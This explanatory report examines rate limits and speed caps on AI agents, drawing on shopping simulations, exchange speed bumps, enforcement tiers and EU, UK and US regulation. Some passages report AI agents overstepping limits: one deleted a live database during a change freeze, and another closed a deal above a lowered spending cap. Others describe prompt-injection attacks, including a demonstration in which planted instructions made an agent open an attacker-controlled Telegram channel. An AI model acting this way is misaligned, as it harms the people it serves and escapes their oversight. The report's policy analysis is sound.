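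Telling the agent to wait may not be enough. In the shop with 2,112 products, Li and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate from 0% to 13.3% by instructing it to search broadly and verify before buying. They raised the rate to 80% with software that fixed the customer's requirements at the start and gave the agent a tool to check whether it had searched enough. Both improved rates come from only 15 runs each. In a separate comparison, the software made the agent take 2.6 times as long. A buyer could also cap the speed of their own agent by having the payment tool block payment until the deadline passes or five quotes arrive.

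Shops' own rate limits can slow a thorough search. Li and colleagues' simulated shops, like many real ones, stop a visitor for a robot check after 80 requests in five minutes. An agent would therefore need more than five minutes to open all 88 pages of results without triggering the check.

A marketplace could also make every agent wait. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) describes frequent batch auctions, which treat all orders arriving within the same interval as simultaneous, shifting competition from speed towards price. Agents may respond by learning to delay strategically. But in a simulation in *The Effects of Latency on a Progressive Second-Price Auction* (2025), 50 buyers who reviewed the market one-seventeenth as often, and whose bids took 17 times as long to arrive, did as well as 50 faster buyers with identical preferences.

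When a buyer compares offers at the same time, sellers compete on price and quality. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 11 models compete as sellers in sealed-bid auctions, where bidders can't see each other's offers. The models that won the most customers, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, were often not the most profitable, and the most profitable made less than a third of what was possible with perfect hindsight. A capped supplier that uses its extra time to price well might therefore earn more than a faster one.

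### Restraint over a shared resource

Buyers who are willing to wait don't help a capped agent when agents compete for something that runs out. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails here, because an organisation whose agents hold back is "quickly out-extracted" by those whose agents don't. They cite a simulation in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. In most rounds, the models quickly exhausted the resource, although a sustainable strategy was available.

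Suppose ten firms share a data service that answers at most 10,000 requests a day. One firm limits itself to its fair share of 1,000 and spreads them evenly over 24 hours. The other nine let their agents run freely, and the service reaches its daily limit at noon. By then the careful firm has made only 500 requests, and its rivals have used the other 500 in its share, making about 1,056 requests each.

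If the service instead guarantees each firm 1,000 requests a day, the careful firm can space them out as it likes without losing any. This is why Reid and colleagues want whoever runs the shared system to enforce the limits through quotas, prices or automatic throttling when total use gets too high. They cite older research on commons such as fisheries, which found that people can sustain them with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations.

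Restraint also gets harder as the number of firms grows. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm that automates a task keeps all of the savings but bears only its share of the market's lost demand. If automating a task saves $20 and destroys $60 of demand, a firm in a market of two bears $30 of the loss and does not automate, but a firm in a market of ten bears only $6 and does. The same arithmetic would apply to buyers' trust in sales agents if one supplier's bad quotes made buyers wary of all suppliers.

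### When the faster party is an attacker

In computer security, the faster party may be a criminal, so no rule or waiting buyer will slow it down. Machines can already do much security work without people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which automated systems had to find and fix software flaws without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

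Say an attacker breaks into a company's network and takes over another computer every two minutes. If the defending agent has to wait 15 minutes for a person to approve cutting off the first computer, the attacker takes over seven more. Ghanem argues that an approval step like this is a bottleneck, and that organisations will remove it.

Ghanem proposes that an accountable person instead approve a set of actions in advance, which he calls an *action envelope*. The person decides what kinds of action the machine may take and within what bounds. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The machine takes these actions at full speed, and people audit them afterwards. Any action outside the envelope needs approval first, and the machine may not take it if there is no time to get approval.

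For example, the company could let its agent disconnect any employee's laptop for up to an hour if the laptop appears to be sending out stolen data. If the agent were wrong, one person would lose up to an hour of work. Wiping the laptop would be outside the envelope, because nobody could undo it. Ghanem's own examples include slowing a burst of login attempts that use stolen passwords and diverting traffic meant to overwhelm a server.

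Limits on the agent matter because an attacker could fake the signs of a break-in to make it shut down the company's own network. If the agent could disconnect only ten computers an hour, the damage would be small, but the agent couldn't keep up with an attacker who takes over 30 an hour. The company could set a higher limit for laptops and not let the agent disconnect the payment servers.

Ghanem emphasizes reversibility partly because of a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite its user's freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a snapshot. But it can be hard to tell in advance which actions are reversible. Reconnecting a hospital's computer takes a minute, yet the hour it spent offline may have harmed a patient. Ghanem's wider framework is a proposal with hypotheses for others to test, so there are no results on how well envelopes work.

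The packaging supplier could use the same idea. Its agent could immediately send quotes for standard boxes that are under $2,000 and within 5% of the list price, while an employee checks the rest. If 90% of requests meet those conditions, the supplier competes at full speed for 27 of the 30 orders an hour, and the employee has three quotes an hour to check. This helps most if the expensive mistakes are among the quotes the employee checks.

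### Where speed matters less

The capping game assumes that the faster supplier wins everything, but speed may matter far less in much of business. An hour's hold adds about 2% to the wait for boxes that take two days to arrive, and a day's review adds about the same to the six weeks that a customer's lawyers take to approve a contract. *CEO-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on running a simulated business, includes such delays in sales to large companies, where buyers take time to reply and several people have to review the purchase. Its designers assumed these delays, so the benchmark can't show how common they are.

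Existing customer relationships leave less business for suppliers to compete over. If loyal customers place most of the orders and only $40,000 of profit is open to competition, removing the cap gains the supplier $20,000, which is less than the $25,000 it costs. Even inside companies, people often determine how fast work gets done. Anthropic's interactive agents already spent most of their time waiting for a person, so a short hold on their actions would have added little delay.

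Slow delivery doesn't protect a supplier with a speed-capped agent if the buyer's agent accepts the first quote. Even if two suppliers both take two days to deliver the boxes, the order goes to the one that sent a quote in five seconds. Delays in contracts and delivery limit the business lost to a speed cap only if the buyer also takes its time to choose.

### Firms that advertise limits

Some companies, such as Walmart and American Express, already present limits on shopping agents as a selling point. These examples are weak evidence about the capping game because the limits apply to customers' own agents, so neither company slows its own sales. Walmart's system is also too new to show an effect on sales.

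Amazon bars outside shopping agents while Walmart allows them limited access, so the two may become a useful comparison. If agents bring in many customers, Walmart should gain sales that Amazon loses. That would show that limited access is better than none, but not whether a seller with a slower agent can keep up with a seller whose agent is faster. Stock exchanges offer a more direct comparison, because some slowed down trading while their rivals stayed fast.

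## Exchanges that slowed trading while rivals stayed fast

Several stock and derivatives exchanges have added delays, called speed bumps, while other exchanges kept trading the same securities at full speed. The delays last between a third of a millisecond and a few milliseconds (thousandths of a second). Traders could choose between a slow exchange and a fast one, so these cases show whether a slow market can keep its customers.

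### Why traders race for microseconds

Exchanges rely on *market makers*, firms that offer both to buy and to sell a share and earn the gap between the two prices, called the *spread*. Say a market maker offers shares at $10.01 when the price on another exchange jumps to $10.10. Until the market maker cancels the old offer, anyone can buy at $10.01 and resell for nine cents more. Traders call this *sniping*. Only the first trader to arrive gets the shares, so traders can profit from being even a microsecond (a millionth of a second) faster than their rivals, however fast they all are.

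Market makers widen their spreads to cover what they lose to snipers, so investors who never race also pay more to trade. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) cites a study in which such races made up 22% of trading in the 100 largest London shares. By the study's estimate, eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. Three firms won 55% of the races, and the losers were mostly the same few firms.

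Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, describe a natural experiment involving a microwave network between Chicago and New York that gives a few traders a tiny head start. When bad weather interrupts the network, those traders lose their lead and spreads narrow, so other investors get better prices.

But fast traders also make markets, which usually narrows the spread. A delay is therefore most likely to help investors if it stops the sniping without hindering the market making.

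### How a speed bump works

Suppose that after the price jumps, the fastest sniper's order reaches the exchange in 100 microseconds and the market maker's cancellation in 300. A delay of 350 microseconds changes the result only if the cancellation doesn't have to wait:

| Who waits | Sniper's order takes effect after | Cancellation takes effect after | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 microseconds | 300 microseconds | Sniper |
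| Everyone | 450 microseconds | 650 microseconds | Sniper |
| Only traders accepting an offer | 450 microseconds | 300 microseconds | Market maker |

The exemptions therefore matter more than the delay itself, and exchanges have chosen different ones:

| Exchange | Delay | Who waits | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX, United States | 350 microseconds | Everyone who sends, changes or cancels an order | Price updates that IEX itself makes to pegged orders |
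| TSX Alpha, Canada | 1 to 3 milliseconds, at random | Traders accepting an offer | Orders that can only wait for a match, if they are large enough |
| Eurex, Germany | 1 or 3 milliseconds | Traders accepting an offer | Waiting orders, which their owners can change or cancel at once |

A *pegged order* has no fixed price and follows the best prices on other exchanges. IEX changes the price of these orders without delay, so the old price is gone by the time a sniper's order has waited 350 microseconds. Aramian and Comerton-Forde point out that IEX has a reputation for treating everyone alike but favours pegged orders.

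### The dispute over TSX Alpha

TSX Alpha introduced its speed bump on 21 September 2015, and two groups of researchers disagree about how it affected trading costs. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2016) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that it made trading more expensive across Canada.

Their explanation starts with large orders, such as a pension fund buying 10,000 shares when four exchanges each show 2,500 for sale. The fund's software sends an order to each exchange at the same time. Three orders trade immediately, while the one at Alpha waits. Alpha's market makers see the other three trades, guess that a big buyer is about to push the price up, and cancel their offers before the fourth order takes effect. The fund gets 7,500 shares and pays more for the rest. Someone who buys 200 shares on Alpha alone doesn't alert the market makers and gets the displayed price.

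After the change, the share of Alpha's displayed offers that vanished in this way rose from about 14% to about 60%. Trades on Alpha that looked institutional fell by half. Alpha's market makers could now avoid the large orders that cost them money, so market makers on the other exchanges received more of those orders and charged more. Chen and colleagues estimate that spreads across the market widened by 0.66 basis points, or 66 cents on $10,000 of shares.

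Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018) studied the same event in a Bank of Canada working paper, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, and found no material effect on market-wide trading costs. One measure of the spread improved by about 0.6 basis points, against an average of 13.5, but the statistical evidence for that was weak.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement:

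- **Coverage.** Chen and colleagues used a commercial data feed and analysed four exchanges. Anderson and colleagues had the regulator's records from every Canadian trading venue.
- **Who was trading.** The regulator's records identify each trading desk. Chen and colleagues had to infer the type of trader, largely from whether an order went to several exchanges at once. But Anderson and colleagues found that institutions which used Alpha heavily sent fewer such orders after the change, so an order to a single exchange became a less reliable sign of a small investor.
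- **Comparison group.** Anderson and colleagues compared 240 Canadian shares with 207 American ones of similar price and company size. This removes changes that affected both countries. They also left out the month around the switch, when Alpha's market share was moving.

The Bank of Canada paper also contradicts a step in Chen and colleagues' explanation. If Alpha had drawn small investors away from the other exchanges, those exchanges' share of small investors' trades should have fallen. The share going to exchanges with ordinary fees, including Toronto's main one, rose from 68.6% to 76.3%. This was partly because Alpha's owner closed another of its trading venues on the same day, and that venue's customers had to trade elsewhere.

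The Bank of Canada's estimate of the average cost is more convincing because it uses fuller data, but it doesn't show that offers stopped vanishing. The institutions that used Alpha most got 4.8 percentage points more of their orders filled relative to light users, but there is mild evidence that they also paid slightly more.

Neither study isolates the effect of the delay. On the day it introduced the delay, Alpha set a minimum size for exempt orders and started paying traders who accept offers while charging those who post them. It also lost a legal protection that required brokers to respect its prices.

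### Better prices on Eurex and IEX

Eurex gives a cleaner test because Euronext, a rival of about the same size, traded the same products without a delay. In June 2019, Eurex began delaying any order to trade French share options by three milliseconds if the order would accept an offer already posted. Eurex handled 51% of that year's trading in these options, and Euronext handled 49%.

Le Moign compared trades on the two exchanges during 2019, covering the five months before the change and the seven months after. For options available on both, spreads on Eurex fell by 8.5% and the quantity on offer at the best price rose by 17.3%. Euronext improved too, with spreads down 7.2% and the quantity up 23.7%. High-frequency traders seemed to become less active on Eurex and more active on Euronext, although Le Moign could identify them only indirectly.

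The improvement on Euronext is surprising because a theoretical model by Brolley and Cimon had predicted that snipers would move to the fast exchange and make its prices worse. Le Moign suggests that the newcomers may have competed harder with one another. Something unrelated may also have made options on these companies easier to trade that year. For options listed only on Eurex, the speed bump reduced high-frequency trading but had no other clear effect.

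Studies disagree about the effect on trading volume. Le Moign's 2024 paper reports a short-term fall of 5.1% on Eurex, the 2022 version found increases on both exchanges, and a study by the French markets regulator found no significant change. Eurex's share of the market stayed at roughly half throughout the year.

Le Moign cites a study by Hu that found spreads narrowed by about 3% after IEX became a full exchange in 2016. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite a study by Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain that found lower trading costs across the whole US market, but they doubt that such findings can show much, since IEX had only about 2% of trading and is unlikely to have had much effect on the whole market.

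In 2016 the European exchange Aquis went further than a delay by barring firms trading for themselves from accepting other people's offers, though they could still post their own. Aramian and Comerton-Forde liken this to an infinite speed bump. A study they review found that spreads on Aquis fell by 11%, the quantity on offer at the best price doubled, and other exchanges were not harmed.

### A laboratory race

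Trading firms don't publish what they spend on speed, so Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, built a small market in a laboratory. In groups of three, 56 management students competed over 32 rounds. Before each round, students received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on a faster connection. The first student whose order arrived won 100 coins, unless a computer playing the market maker had already cancelled its offer, in which case nobody won.

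The arithmetic shows why the exemption matters. Arrival times in the experiment were random, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If a fixed delay *D* applies to the students but not to the market maker, each student's chance of winning becomes

chance without the delay × *e*^(−*D*/*M*),

where *M* is the average time the market maker takes to cancel and *e* is about 2.718. Say *M* and *D* are both five seconds. Each student's chance is then 37% of what it was, and any extra chance that a student buys with a faster connection shrinks in the same proportion. If the delay applies to the market maker as well, everyone arrives five seconds later in the same order, and speed is worth as much as before.

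The students behaved roughly as this suggests. Without a speed bump, they spent 75% of their coins on speed. A delay that exempted the market maker cut spending by 20%, and lengthening that delay by two seconds cut it by about another 8%. A delay for everyone made no difference. Spending never approached zero, because the students were racing one another as well as the computer. Khapko and Zoican had expected a random delay like Alpha's to increase spending, since a trader gains more from being fast when a rival might draw a longer wait. They found no significant difference between random and fixed delays.

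Students playing for coins are a rough substitute for trading firms, and delays of several seconds are thousands of times longer than those on real exchanges. The finding on equal delays is the most reliable because it also follows from arithmetic.

### Batch auctions, and why exchanges may not adopt them

The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015 to end the race among traders to be fastest. The exchange would match all orders from the same interval, say a tenth of a second, at a single price.

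Suppose the market maker's offer to sell at $10.01 has gone stale because the share is now worth $10.10. If the market maker cancels the offer before the interval ends, nobody can snipe it. If it doesn't, several snipers may want the same shares, and since none of them counts as first, they have to outbid one another. The price rises towards $10.10, and the market maker sells for about what the shares are worth.

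In a batch auction, speed still matters for news that breaks just before an interval closes. A sniper who is one millisecond faster than the market maker has an advantage for about 1% of a 100-millisecond interval. Khapko and Zoican cite a laboratory study by Aldrich and López Vargas in which trading was easier in batch auctions than in continuous trading. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* notes the drawback that prices adjust less continuously.

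Budish, Lee and Shim later examined whether exchanges would adopt batch auctions on their own, in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*. They argue that US exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they earn little from them. The exchanges make their money by selling speed, in the form of fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside the exchange's own. Batch auctions would make those products much less valuable.

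An exchange that switched alone would attract investors who are tired of paying for the race. Its rivals would then copy it, competition would push fees down again, and all of them would have lost their income from speed. Established exchanges that foresee this have good reason not to switch. A newcomer has no such income to protect, but others may copy its design before it recovers its setup costs. Budish, Lee and Shim therefore think a small intervention by regulators might be enough, such as giving the first exchange to switch temporary exclusive rights to the design.

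The incentives here are the reverse of those in the capping game, where each packaging supplier gained by speeding up but both lost when both did it. One exchange could gain by slowing down, but the established exchanges lose as a group if they all do, so cooperation among them would keep the market fast.

Speed bumps threaten an exchange's income less, but Aramian and Comerton-Forde still think exchanges hesitate to adopt them because high-frequency traders might take their business elsewhere. Those traders account for much of the volume on which exchanges earn fees.

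### What became of the slow exchanges

IEX survived and has recently grown. It puts its share of all US stock trading at 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the figure Aramian and Comerton-Forde gave in 2023. Slightly more than half of US stock trading happens off exchanges, so IEX's share of on-exchange trading is larger, at 8.6%. IEX's president, Bryan Harkins, put that on-exchange share at 6% at the end of 2025 in Markets Media's *Outlook 2026* (2025). The broker Rosenblatt counted a record 4.43% of all trading for IEX in July 2026. Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) shows IEX losing 0.24 percentage points in August, more than any other venue.

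In Markets Media's *IEX Grows Displayed Market Share*, Harkins attributes the growth to the speed bump and a formula that predicts when a price is about to go stale. Both probably help, but the delay has been 350 microseconds since 2013, while visible trading on IEX has grown more than fivefold since June 2024, so something else must have changed. One candidate is the payments IEX makes to traders who post visible offers. It introduced another set of these payments in 2026, according to the Federal Register.

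The law has also helped IEX. The US trade-through rule generally bars brokers from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange. The SEC decided that IEX's prices count despite the delay, so brokers can't ignore IEX for being slow when it shows the best price. Canada has a similar rule, but its regulators approved Alpha's random delay on condition that Alpha's prices lose this protection. Alpha's market share fell from just under 15% to about 4% after the relaunch, then recovered towards 10% within about a year. The new fees probably contributed to the fall, because market makers now had to pay to post offers. *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO* (Basar, 2026) reports that the SEC has proposed abolishing the US rule. Abolition would test whether a slow exchange can keep its customers when brokers are free to bypass it.

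Eurex liked its results well enough to extend the delay to all its share and index options by February 2022.

The New York Stock Exchange tried a speed bump and later dropped it. After opposing IEX's application to become an exchange, it proposed the same delay as IEX's for its own smaller exchange, NYSE American, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American*. The delay began in 2017, and in November 2019 NYSE (2019) announced that it would remove it to improve market quality. Without a trial that kept everything else the same, it is hard to say whether the delay itself had failed.

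The SEC blocked another attempt in February 2020. The exchange operator Cboe had wanted to delay traders accepting offers on its EDGA exchange by up to four milliseconds, while letting market makers cancel at once. CFO's *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020) contrasts the plan with IEX's delay, which applies to all orders to buy or sell. According to Zwirb, in *SEC Rejects Cboe EDGA Exchange-Proposed Trading Speed Bump*, the SEC's investor advocate had criticised the plan for favouring some market participants over others. This is awkward for regulators because, in the laboratory results, the delay that treats everyone alike is the one that does nothing to ease the race for speed.

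### How far the comparison carries over to agents

None of these delays gives a person time to act. Even the 16-second reviews in Hossain and colleagues' study took more than 5,000 times as long as Eurex's longer delay. Speed bumps change which machine's order arrives first, and no exchange introduced one so that a person could check an order. They are evidence about competition and about who profits from exemptions.

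These exchanges offer little evidence about how a supplier would compete if it capped only its own sales agent. They more closely resemble a marketplace that delays its agents while a competing marketplace doesn't. Eurex's experience suggests that such a marketplace can keep its customers if the delay protects people who were losing to faster traders. IEX's experience suggests that it may stay small for a long time. Both exchanges delayed trades too briefly for an ordinary customer to notice, and a marketplace that held purchases for an hour would inconvenience its users far more.

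The lesson about exemptions applies more directly to AI agents. Suppose a marketplace holds every purchase by an agent for an hour so that the buyer can review it, but lets sellers withdraw their offers in the meantime. Sellers' agents will cancel and relist the goods at a higher price if the market price rises during the hour, and let the sale go through if it falls. Buyers would often lose offers they had accepted, much as the pension fund did on Alpha, and prices have far more time to move in an hour than in three milliseconds.

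The marketplace could hold sellers to their offers during the delay. But the review is pointless unless buyers can cancel, and that would let them back out whenever the price fell. Sellers would raise their prices to cover that risk, and a longer review period would cost buyers more.

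## Who could enforce the limits

A marketplace can make every agent on it wait, but it can't slow an agent that buys elsewhere. Every possible enforcer is similarly unable to slow some activity. For a deployer, the amount it can't slow increases as its agents start to deal with other organisations.

### How control moves out of the deployer's reach

Reid and colleagues sort the settings in which agents meet into three tiers, according to the minimum rules that bind any two agents there.

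Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent involved. The online shop's refund agents work this way, so the shop can cap them as it likes.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations send agents into a shared setting whose rules they have all accepted. If the shop's purchasing agent joins a packaging marketplace, the shop still sets that agent's limits, but only the marketplace can limit the suppliers' agents, and the shop has to trust it to do so.

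In *open environments*, no shared rules exist. For example, the purchasing agent might email any supplier it finds on the web. The shop can decide whom the agent deals with and how much money to risk, but it can't influence how fast the suppliers' agents act.

An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to operate its agents, however capable they are. It can also enter a tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a business may believe it runs a closed system when a customer has connected their own agent. If a shop allows 20 refunds an hour and one customer's agent files 5,000 claims in an hour, the limit protects the shop's money, but honest customers have to wait behind those claims.

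Mistakes also become harder to undo once an order leaves the shop. The shop can correct its own records by itself, but after a supplier has shipped the boxes, cancelling takes the supplier's cooperation or a legal dispute. A limit that applies before an order goes out is therefore more useful than one that applies afterwards.

### What each enforcer can see and stop

| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can slow or stop | What escapes it |
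|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its agents' actions and its reviewers' workload | Anything that passes through its limiter | Other organisations' agents, and agents that staff run without permission |
| Model provider | The text that goes into and out of its model | The whole agent, by answering slowly or not at all | Agents on other companies' models, or on models people run themselves |
| Platform or service | The actions that reach it, whichever model planned them | Those actions, before they take effect | Actions elsewhere, and one person behind many accounts |
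| Bank or payment network | Amount, payee and time | Payments | Harm without a payment, and money held elsewhere |
| National regulator | What firms report, and the records it can demand | Firms in its jurisdiction, through rules and fines | People abroad, and breaches that leave no record |
| States acting together | What members share | Firms that would otherwise move to a laxer member | Countries that don't join |

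The deployer has the best information, because it alone knows how many refunds its staff can check. It also bears many of the losses. But it can raise its own limit whenever it gets busy, and outsiders would rarely find out. A deployer that competes on speed has a strong reason to raise it.

A deployer's limit can also fail because a change doesn't reach the agent. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is then the marketplace's dispute process. A limiter that checked the current figure when the agent committed to the deal would have stopped it.

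A model provider could notice faults that no single deployer would. If a model update makes agents repeat failed payments, each shop sees a few odd refunds, but the provider could find the same pattern at thousands of customers. To find it, the provider would have to inspect what customers' agents are doing, and many businesses would object. Slowing agents also reduces the provider's revenue, since providers usually charge for the text a model reads and writes. Unless the law makes providers pay for agents' mistakes, they have little reason to set limits tighter than their own capacity requires.

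Provider limits don't apply to open-weight models that people run on their own or rented computers. The developer never receives the requests, so it can't count or refuse them. Its licence could forbid more than 1,000 actions an hour, but it couldn't detect a breach, and users could delete any limiter that came with the files. Tight limits at the providers might push the users who most want speed towards these models.

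The services that agents call are therefore the main check on agents that people host themselves, because even those agents need a shop to take their orders or a mail server to accept their messages. A service benefits from limits that keep out spam and protect its customers, but it loses some sales. It may also use limits against competitors. For example, a shop could let its own assistant search 100 times a minute and outside assistants only five, and present the difference as a safety measure.

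Agents can also leave a platform that limits them. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent add a connection to the messaging app Telegram. The agent, built on the open-source program OpenClaw, then took messages there from an attacker's bot. A limit on the original channel would not have covered those messages.

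No single platform can stop a fault that spreads across several. Suppose many agents use the same online translation tool, and an attacker hides instructions in its responses. Agents at dozens of organisations may pass the instructions on within hours. The tool's operator can take it down, but the companies involved would have to act together to stop the agents that already carry the instructions, and Reid and colleagues point out that they have no forum for doing so. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it ordered such a halt and caused disruption.

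Banks can refuse a payment no matter what software requested it, and they already enforce payment caps. In a 2025 trial by Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. Similar sharing might help banks spot an agent that spends through several of them at once.

Some of the checks banks use to confirm who is paying don't suit agents, which can't, for example, supply a customer's fingerprint. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators may turn to tokens that a user links to an agent for a limited time and purpose. The time limit would restrict how long a faulty agent could keep spending. The firm also expects that the UK's scheme for reimbursing victims of certain payment scams will need to cover manipulated agents. Payment companies that have to refund such losses will want lower caps.

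### Linking an agent to an accountable person

A limit of 20 posts an hour for each agent does little to restrain a person who can register any number of agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them. That is about 88 agents per person, which could together post about 1,760 times an hour under that limit.

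The limit therefore has to apply to the person or company behind the agent, and the platform needs an identifier for each agent that reliably leads to them. Penalties need the same link, because a banned agent could otherwise return under a new name, and because an agent, unlike an employee, has no reason to fear dismissal or a lawsuit.

Even inside one organisation, the link between an agent and whoever is responsible for it is often missing. Several agents may share a login, one agent may serve many people without recording whose task it is doing, or the company may never have named an owner for the agent. If the shop's refund and purchasing agents share a login at the payment company and one of them goes wrong, the payment company can only block both. If each running copy had its own identifier, the payment company could block only the faulty one. Reid and colleagues say mature standards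 already exist for closing these gaps.

No organisation issues the identifiers across the open internet. A company that sells agents can issue them for its own products, but it gains nothing by issuing them for other people's agents, and nobody issues them for self-hosted agents. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that made encrypted connections to websites nearly universal by issuing the certificates they need. No organisation has the funding and standing to do the same for agents. The task also looks harder, because Let's Encrypt only has to check that an applicant controls a web address, while an agent's certificate would have to show who is responsible for it.

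It is also hard to withdraw an identifier when there is no central authority for everyone to check. Current decentralised systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for weeks. A rate limit makes it less dangerous for an agent to keep its credentials for a while after losing its authority. If credentials last an hour and the agent may take 20 actions an hour, it can take at most 20 more.

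Platforms could give people a reason to identify their agents by offering identified ones a higher limit. All anonymous agents would have to share one allowance, say 1,000 requests an hour, because someone could get around a low limit on each agent by creating thousands of them. But if honest anonymous users send 100 requests in an hour when someone else sends 9,900, only about ten of the honest requests will get through.

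### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to override the system and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The safeguards must suit the system's risks and autonomy. The article sets no maximum number of actions, minimum delay or review time. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two people confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. No guidance under the Act appears to set a speed or frequency limit either.

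Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but *Regulating AI Agents* explains that they aren't necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products and in eight listed areas, which include education, employment and the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't.

The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

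Even then, the deployer's duties are loosely defined. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that deployers have to assign oversight to competent people, and that their duty to monitor the system depends on the provider's instructions. Providers could therefore use those instructions to set a binding limit. If the instructions allow no more than 20 decisions an hour per reviewer, deployers have to comply, because the Act requires them to follow the instructions. Providers may hesitate to do this, since customers could choose a competitor's system without a limit.

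A regulator might also argue that nobody can effectively oversee an agent that finishes before a person could press the stop button. Article 14 would then cap an agent's speed without setting a numerical limit. No court can have settled this, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

### The UK's plans for agents in finance

The UK has no general AI law, so each regulator deals with agents in its own field. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, set out its plans in Rusu's October speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), the framework will cover agents' identity, the authority that users delegate to them, accountability and execution. A limit would fit most naturally under delegated authority, because a customer who lets an agent spend £200 a day has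 not authorised it to spend more.

The plans follow a March report by Payment Expert (2026) that the FCA would consider whether payment rules need to change for agents. They also follow the Mills Review, a study for the FCA, which recommended a trusted framework for agentic finance, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA worries most about agents that move money, arrange loans or invest at speed and scale. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the agent. They must show that they know how much autonomy the agent has and which controls will contain its risks in real time.

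Firms also have to prepare for customers' agents. They should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and whether to accept its payments. This makes banks responsible for part of the enforcement. Technology companies may also need the FCA's authorisation, depending on what their agents do. A week later, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers. The expectations, as Albu describes them, leave the size of any limit to the firm.

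Other British authorities are working on related measures. According to Pinsent Masons, the Treasury has given high priority to a trust framework for agents' payments that includes standard ways to verify an agent's identity. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Bank of England has raised the possibility of rules designed for autonomous agents and the need for kill switches that protect markets.

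Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises a paper in which the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications found that one agent can trigger the duties of all four. These duties can conflict. A log detailed enough to prove that an agent kept to its limit may hold more personal data than the data protection regulator would like. A platform's cap on outside agents could please the financial regulator but worry the competition authority.

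### Guidance in Singapore and proposals in the United States

Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary and leaves deployers to choose their own numbers.

By early December 2026, members of the U.S. Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. According to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which is different from limiting how often an agent acts.

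American standards work on AI agents concentrates on identity and security. The standards agency NIST began an initiative on them in February 2026 and asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. Such standards are usually voluntary, but regulators and platforms could later require them.

None of these jurisdictions has a general numerical limit on how often or how quickly AI agents may act. The closest rules apply to trading firms, but each firm chooses its own limits.

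A law that set a single limit for all agents would make little sense. A cap of 20 refunds an hour may still allow too many for one employee to check, while a cap of 20 order look-ups an hour would make a customer service agent useless. The law could instead prescribe how limits are set, for example by requiring deployers to show that their agents take risky actions no faster than people can review them.

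### Whether regulators can check

Legal scholars doubt that oversight works at the speed of agents. *Regulating AI Agents* describes oversight at that speed as difficult in practice, and adds that a kill switch depends on someone anticipating the event that should trigger it. Noam Kolt, who co-wrote that paper, makes a broader argument in *Governing AI Agents*, a forthcoming law review article. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways to control human agents, may fail with software that makes uninterpretable decisions very quickly and in very large numbers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* raises the concern that organisations will cut back on oversight once it becomes a bottleneck.

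Assessments can also go out of date. Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices, and the second attempt went much better than the first. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An assessment in one office would have been a poor guide to the other, but a $200 spending cap would have limited spending in both.

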